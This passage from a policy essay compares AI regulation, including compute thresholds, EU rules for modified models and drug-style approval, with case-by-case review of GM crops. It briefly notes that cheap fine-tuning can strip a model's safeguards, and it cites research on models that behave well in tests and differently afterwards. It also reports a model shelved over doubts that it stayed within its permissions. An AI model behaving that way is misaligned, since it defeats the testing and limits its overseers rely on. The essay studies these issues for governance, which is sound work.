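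Another problem with a capability trigger is that someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether it qualifies. Under the order, developers decide which models to submit. A mandatory version would need a way to choose which models to test, and compute is the obvious candidate.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, July 2025) would apply rules based on the company. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

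The argument for a trigger based on company spending is partly practical. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, and they change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often. A high spending threshold also exempts small firms.

The other part of the argument is that some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that lets a foreign government build powerful models, or might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Risks can also arise from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that does. Reviewers who examined each model separately could pass both and miss what the company can do with them together.

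They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. The comparison is fair for a model that the developer runs on its own computers and keeps changing, but weaker for one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, because the developer has little control over it after release.

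Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that there would be few firms to watch. The second, harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less. They admit they have no very good answer. They think regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but not enough.

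They also discuss hybrid laws, in which a model's training compute triggers duties that cover the whole company. SB 53, which passed a few months later, has much of this structure. But its company test uses revenue, while theirs uses spending, so under SB 53 a new company with rich investors and few customers could spend billions of dollars on training and still avoid most of its requirements.

### What counts as a new model

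Any law that requires a review of each new model has to define "new". GMO regulators can use the transformation event as their unit of review because they can locate it in the plant's DNA. AI developers continually fine-tune their models, combine them, and train smaller ones to imitate larger ones, so the boundary between models is partly a matter of convention.

Under EU rules, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changes it. For the original developer, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, in which the model acquires its general abilities. Everything the developer does to it afterwards, even after release, belongs to the same model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), this is true however extensive the later development is. The developer must still assess and reduce systemic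 risks throughout the model's life, and must keep counting the compute in case a smaller model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP.

Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cutoff would be 2 × 10²⁵. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

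The Commission set the limit as a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed amount of compute would therefore catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the limit, and its *General FAQ* describes those that do as exceptional.

This test measures the compute used to modify a model, which can be a poor guide to the effect of the change. Someone can train a model to ignore its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and that may matter more to public safety than using far more compute to train it in Portuguese. ANSES made a similar objection to judging edited plants by the size of their edits. However, the Commission calls the one-third rule only indicative, so it could still hold a modifier responsible for a dangerous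 change that took little compute.

The EU has another way to avoid repeating work. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties for models with systemic risk. The code has fewer requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer of such a model need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. The developer can also skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. To qualify, the developer must show comparable benchmark results and no relevant design difference that would raise the risk.

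The rule resembles EFSA's reliance on earlier assessments of single events when it reviews a stack. It sensibly avoids repeated work when a company releases a smaller or cheaper version of a model it has already studied. Its reliability depends on the benchmarks, because two models can score alike on the chosen tests and differ elsewhere. The reference model also needs to have had a full assessment. If developers could compare each model with a predecessor that had qualified only by comparison, small increases in risk could accumulate. The Codex rule on conventional counterparts prevents this in food.

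### How well compute works as a filter

The case for compute thresholds rests mostly on convenience, which matters a lot in a first screen. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability in its guidelines, but notes that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can estimate it before training, when no capability test is possible. A high threshold also spares small developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains California's design as an attempt to regulate only systems that pose risks to society as a whole.

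Brookings also reports the worry that companies may avoid such limits by keeping a model just under 10²⁶ FLOP or arranging their business to stay below $500 million. This is less of a problem in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model that falls just short of the threshold.

Much of the critics' case dates from 2024, when California debated SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that the governor vetoed that September. Many critics expected cheaper computing to push more and more ordinary models over 10²⁶ FLOP, so legislators added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. Evidence soon emerged of the opposite problem, that the threshold could miss capable models. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the smaller o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen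 below the bill's threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models improve when they use more computing power after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

Training compute is hard to define. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and a law has to state whether that compute counts. The EU guidelines have an annex on what to include. Two jurisdictions could count compute differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

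The more basic problem is that developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is California's threshold, would need 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ after *t* years. This falls to 10²⁵, Europe's threshold, when 6ᵗ = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After that, developers could match a model that only just meets California's threshold today while staying below Europe's.

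The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an older, slower estimate, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the same tenfold drop would take almost four and a half years, and a legislature could keep up by revising the law occasionally. At the faster rate, the figure in SB 53 had lost most of its original meaning by the law's first anniversary. Both rates are averages, though, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall more quickly or more slowly.

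Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts compute as California's SB 53 does, these were not frontier models under that law, which therefore required no transparency report on them. The company's general duties would continue as long as at least one of its models had exceeded the threshold. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and may well have covered them all.

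Anthropic added that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high. So although compute is easy for the developer to measure, a regulator who wants to check the figure needs access to the developer's records.

Lowering the thresholds would help only for a while. To keep covering the capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today, the EU would have to divide its threshold by six every year. After about two years and seven months, it would reach 10²³ FLOP, the figure the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and the special class would include nearly every general-purpose model. The Commission can avoid this if it wants to cover only the most advanced models of the day, since their developers may keep using a great deal of compute. But if the concern is a fixed ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs a hospital,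 a compute threshold will eventually miss models that have it, and the ability does not become safer because better models exist.

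## How far GMO experience supports reviewing AI models one by one

Almost nobody cites the case-by-case principle to argue for model-by-model review of AI. People who cite biotechnology in debates about AI usually want other things, such as lighter rules, rules on particular uses, or a voluntary pause in research. Those who want a review before each release tend to cite drug approval instead. GM crops are still worth comparing with AI models, because both multiply and interact after release in a way that pills do not.

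### Who has compared AI with GMOs

*Chuck Schumer's Hasty Plan To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a Reason article opposing regulation, argues that federal AI rules would repeat the history of American crop biotechnology. It says several hundred companies competed in the 1980s, until slow reviews costing more than $100 million per variety left the market to a few giant seed companies. A modified salmon reached consumers 26 years after its developer applied for approval. Reason gives no source for the $100 million figure. It also treats the absence of reported illness from biotech food as a sign that the rules added no safety, but effective reviews could also explain that absence.

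In *What Dolly the sheep can teach us about regulating AI*, published in The Hill, Christopher Caine and the former biotechnology executive David Beier credit temporary pauses and self-regulation for the success of genomics. They want AI rules for particular subjects instead of one central regime.

Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), comes closest to the case-by-case principle. In Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, she describes how American officials decided in the 1980s to apply existing laws to biotechnology: "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing". A bioengineered food that is basically the same as existing food can go on sale with notice but no prior approval, while a truly novel one faces a long process. Daniel Kluttz of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI agreed and said that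 his team also looks hardest at new uses and risks. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on experts from eight fields, similarly says that the risks of a general-purpose technology are easier to assess once someone applies it to a particular use. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this view, because rules that covered only uses would spare general-purpose models a separate review.

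The argument about uses nevertheless fits the OECD's definition, in which a case is a proposal and not just an organism. The closest AI equivalent would be one model in one product. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not propose a single use, and a criminal who wants to use it to break into a hospital's network will not submit that use for review. If an ability is dangerous no matter who uses it, reviewers have to examine the model itself.

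In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) considers genetic engineering alongside nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. He focuses on a different part of the history of genetic engineering, the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, which led to agreed restrictions at the Asilomar conference in 1975. He thinks this approach might suit AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm. The approach depends on shared norms among researchers, which had weakened by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

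*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing a technology that most scientists think is safe but that some commentators warn could cause planet-wide catastrophe. The description would fit either GMOs or AI, but the parallel is about public hopes and fears, not methods of assessment. *Combining AI and new genomic techniques to 'fine-tune' plants* calls for case-by-case assessment of plants that developers design with AI, not of AI models.

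### The comparison with drug approval

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI on a podcast on 6 October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, he wants companies to convince a regulator that an AI product is safe before they release it. He noted that drug makers spend about a billion dollars to do this, and thought AI should face at least a similar requirement. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) adds that the idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended.

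The proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as EU law already does for GMOs. In *He Helped Create Modern AI*, Shibu (2026) presented it as new, but the psychologist Gary Marcus had made a similar proposal to Congress in 2023.

The same Chinese report contains some evidence for reviewing models individually. OpenAI had shelved its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions. The company could not have learned this from the amount of compute used to train the model.

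*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) analyses the comparison between AI regulation and drug approval. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests before a company can take a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. EU authorisation of GM crops fits this definition, so much of the paper's analysis applies to GM crops too.

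In their account, the tests and the veto strengthen each other. Companies test more thoroughly because the regulator sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. A company also has reason to behave well if most of its future profit depends on products that still need approval. This incentive should be strong in AI, where new models quickly replace old ones.

Drug approval works, on this view, because several conditions hold:

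- The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it.
- Scientists know most of the harms to look for and how to measure them.
- The regulator can see that development and testing are taking place.
- There are few enough companies to supervise.

Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI currently meets these conditions poorly, but they say this does not make approval impossible. If training stays expensive, there will be few developers, and the owners of large data centres could notice an unreported training run. Cheaper training would weaken both advantages, and the efficiency gains described earlier are making any given level of capability cheaper to reach.

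In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht goes further and rejects product-style regulation because it doesn't account for how general and autonomous AI is. He would regulate the inputs to AI instead.

There is also disagreement about whether governments could correct a bad system later. Carpenter (2024) suggested in an earlier essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments worthwhile. The experts Microsoft consulted thought early design choices are hard to undo. The GMO record supports the experts. Eight years passed between the 2018 judgment on gene editing and the law that exempts many edited plants, and the exemption will not apply until 2028.

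### Whether the model stays the same, and what to compare it with

An approved GM crop changes little, and a company that crosses it with another approved crop has to apply again. An AI model, however, can change the day after its review. Carpenter and Ezell point to fine-tuning, which alters the model's parameters, and to scaffolding, the software around a model that can, for example, give it tools. Either can change the risk without the regulator's knowledge.

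GMO law partly solves this problem by treating specified changes as new cases. AI law could require a new review when, for example, a developer removes a safeguard or lets a model spend money. The EU's one-third rule for modified models is already a crude version of this, based on compute. Such rules can work while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can enforce them on everyone who has downloaded a copy. For downloadable models, reviewers would have to test the likely modifications in advance, much as EFSA considers the smaller combinations of events that will appear in harvested grain. This would lengthen the review and cover only modifications that someone has thought of.

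The lack of a good comparator is harder to fix. EFSA could judge Bayer's soybean against ordinary soybeans, which people have long eaten. An AI developer can compare a new model with the previous one, but a few months on the market is too short to establish a history of safe use. The Codex principles exclude GM foods as comparators even though some have been on sale for decades.

Reviewers could instead compare what people can do using the model with what they can do using older tools, such as a search engine. This familiar baseline suits questions about misuse, such as whether the model helps a novice get further with a dangerous laboratory procedure. It is less useful for a model that acts on its own for days, since no older tool does anything similar.

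Assessors of crops and drugs also have a better idea of what might go wrong than assessors of AI do. Drug regulators have measured liver damage for decades, and applicants seeking approval for a GM plant work through seven known areas of risk. Carpenter and Ezell argue that some harms from AI have no usable probability and that nobody has yet imagined others. They compare red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also cite research on the possibility that training produces a model that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, a problem that crops do not pose.

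These are good reasons to trust an AI review less than EFSA's opinion on a soybean, but not to prefer a compute threshold, which cannot detect an unimagined harm or a misleading test result either.

### Stages, independence and recall

Staged release suits AI rather well. A developer can first use a model internally, then offer it to selected partners, as Executive Order 14409 envisages, and then widen access while monitoring for problems. Unlike field trials of GM crops, these stages do not depend on growing seasons.

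Even the internal stage carries risk. Carpenter and Ezell observe that thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without much danger. They therefore ask whether some development work, such as a large training run, should need approval too. The partner stage shares a weakness that Bergmans identified in small field trials, where a lack of incidents showed only that the isolation had worked. A month without incidents at trusted companies would likewise show little about what criminals could do with the model, unless someone spent that month attacking it.

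Most of the evidence about GM crops and AI models comes from the companies that develop them, so it is not independent. When the evidence on a GM crop is poor, EFSA can insist on new field trials, as it did with the oilseed rape MS11. In Europe and California, AI developers can release a model without official consent, so they have less reason to repeat a weak study. Carpenter and Ezell add that developers have incentives to limit what they share and that their documentation is patchy. For comparison, they note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A regulator would need far fewer examiners for a few AI companies, but it would be competing with those companies for people who understand the models.

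A review before release matters most when nobody can undo the release. Authorities can only partly undo the release of a GM crop. They can ban the sale of seed, but pollen may already have carried the gene into other fields or wild relatives, and nobody can collect every plant that inherited it. Even so, the gene spreads only as fast as the plants reproduce, and it may die out if it does not help them survive.

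Whether an AI model can be recalled depends on how its developer releases it. A developer can switch off a model within minutes if it runs on the developer's own computers, which is easier than withdrawing any crop. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can make exact copies at almost no cost, and unlike crops, the copies don't need a suitable climate. In Vermeer's historical cases, governments controlled physical things such as fissile material more successfully than knowledge or software, and could not reverse a leak of nuclear secrets. The argument for reviewing each model before release is therefore stronger for downloadable models than for most GM crops, but weaker for hosted models, so long as somebody would notice the harm in time and it could be reversed.

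### The burden in time and money

EFSA gave its opinion on Bayer's soybean about 37 months after declaring the application valid, and the decision on authorisation was still to come. By comparison, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

The average number of models under review at any time equals the rate of release multiplied by the length of a review. If Google kept releasing four models every 49 days and each review took 37 months (about 1,125 days), as at EFSA, it would have about 92 models under review (4/49 × 1,125). If reviews took 30 days, the maximum period of early government access under Executive Order 14409, it would have about 2.4 (4/49 × 30). Google may not keep up this pace, but even one model a quarter would mean about 12 under review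 at EFSA's speed.

A regulator with enough staff could run all these reviews in parallel, but each review would still take three years. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a competitor outside the system could match the model under review with 1/216 of the compute by the end of that time.

The time it takes to review a GM crop is a poor guide to how long an AI review would take, because field trials alone take a season and many AI tests are software that can run overnight. AI trials with human participants take longer.

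Most of the cost figures come from industry. The consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large biotechnology companies for their trade association, CropLife International, and in 2011 put the cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million. About $35 million of this went on regulatory studies and registration, and the rest on discovery and development. In 2022 another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, reported to the same association an average of $115 million and 16.5 years, with a little over a third of the cost due to regulation. The companies supplied the data and would benefit from lighter rules, so these figures are unlikely to be underestimates, which suggests that Reason's $100 million is too high for regulation alone.

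A $35 million review would be a serious but bearable expense for a model that cost several times as much to train. A small company that had spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning could not afford it. At the rate Google released models in the autumn, reviews would cost $140 million in seven weeks, which would encourage any developer to release fewer models or to describe new ones as updates. Reason's worry about large companies is therefore reasonable if every model needs a full review, but much less so if small developers are exempt.

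### What a review of one model can miss

Some harms appear only when many products are in use together. A herbicide-tolerant crop may pass its assessment, but if farmers across a region grow several such crops and spray the same herbicide every year, resistant weeds spread. Annex II of the EU directive therefore requires an analysis of "cumulative long-term effects", meaning the accumulated effects of consents on health and the environment. An applicant can do only part of this analysis, because nobody knows which crops regulators will approve next.

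AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could cause a comparable problem. Carpenter and Ezell warn that interconnectedness may worsen the harm from an otherwise stable process. Agents that work together might repeat one another's mistakes, or have a combination of abilities that no single model has, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of the autonomous agent and the biology model. A reviewer who tested each model separately could miss these risks and approve them all.

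Reviewers could test models in groups as well as individually, but they could not test every group. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 1,013 different groups of two or more, and each new release by a competitor adds more. EFSA's task is easier with stacked crops because it needs to consider only the events in one plant.

The remaining risks require monitoring after release and duties on the companies that run large numbers of agents together. Drug regulation shows that follow-up can easily lapse once a product is on sale. According to a count cited by Carpenter and Ezell, companies made 85 commitments to further studies of drugs approved in the United States in 2008, and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later.
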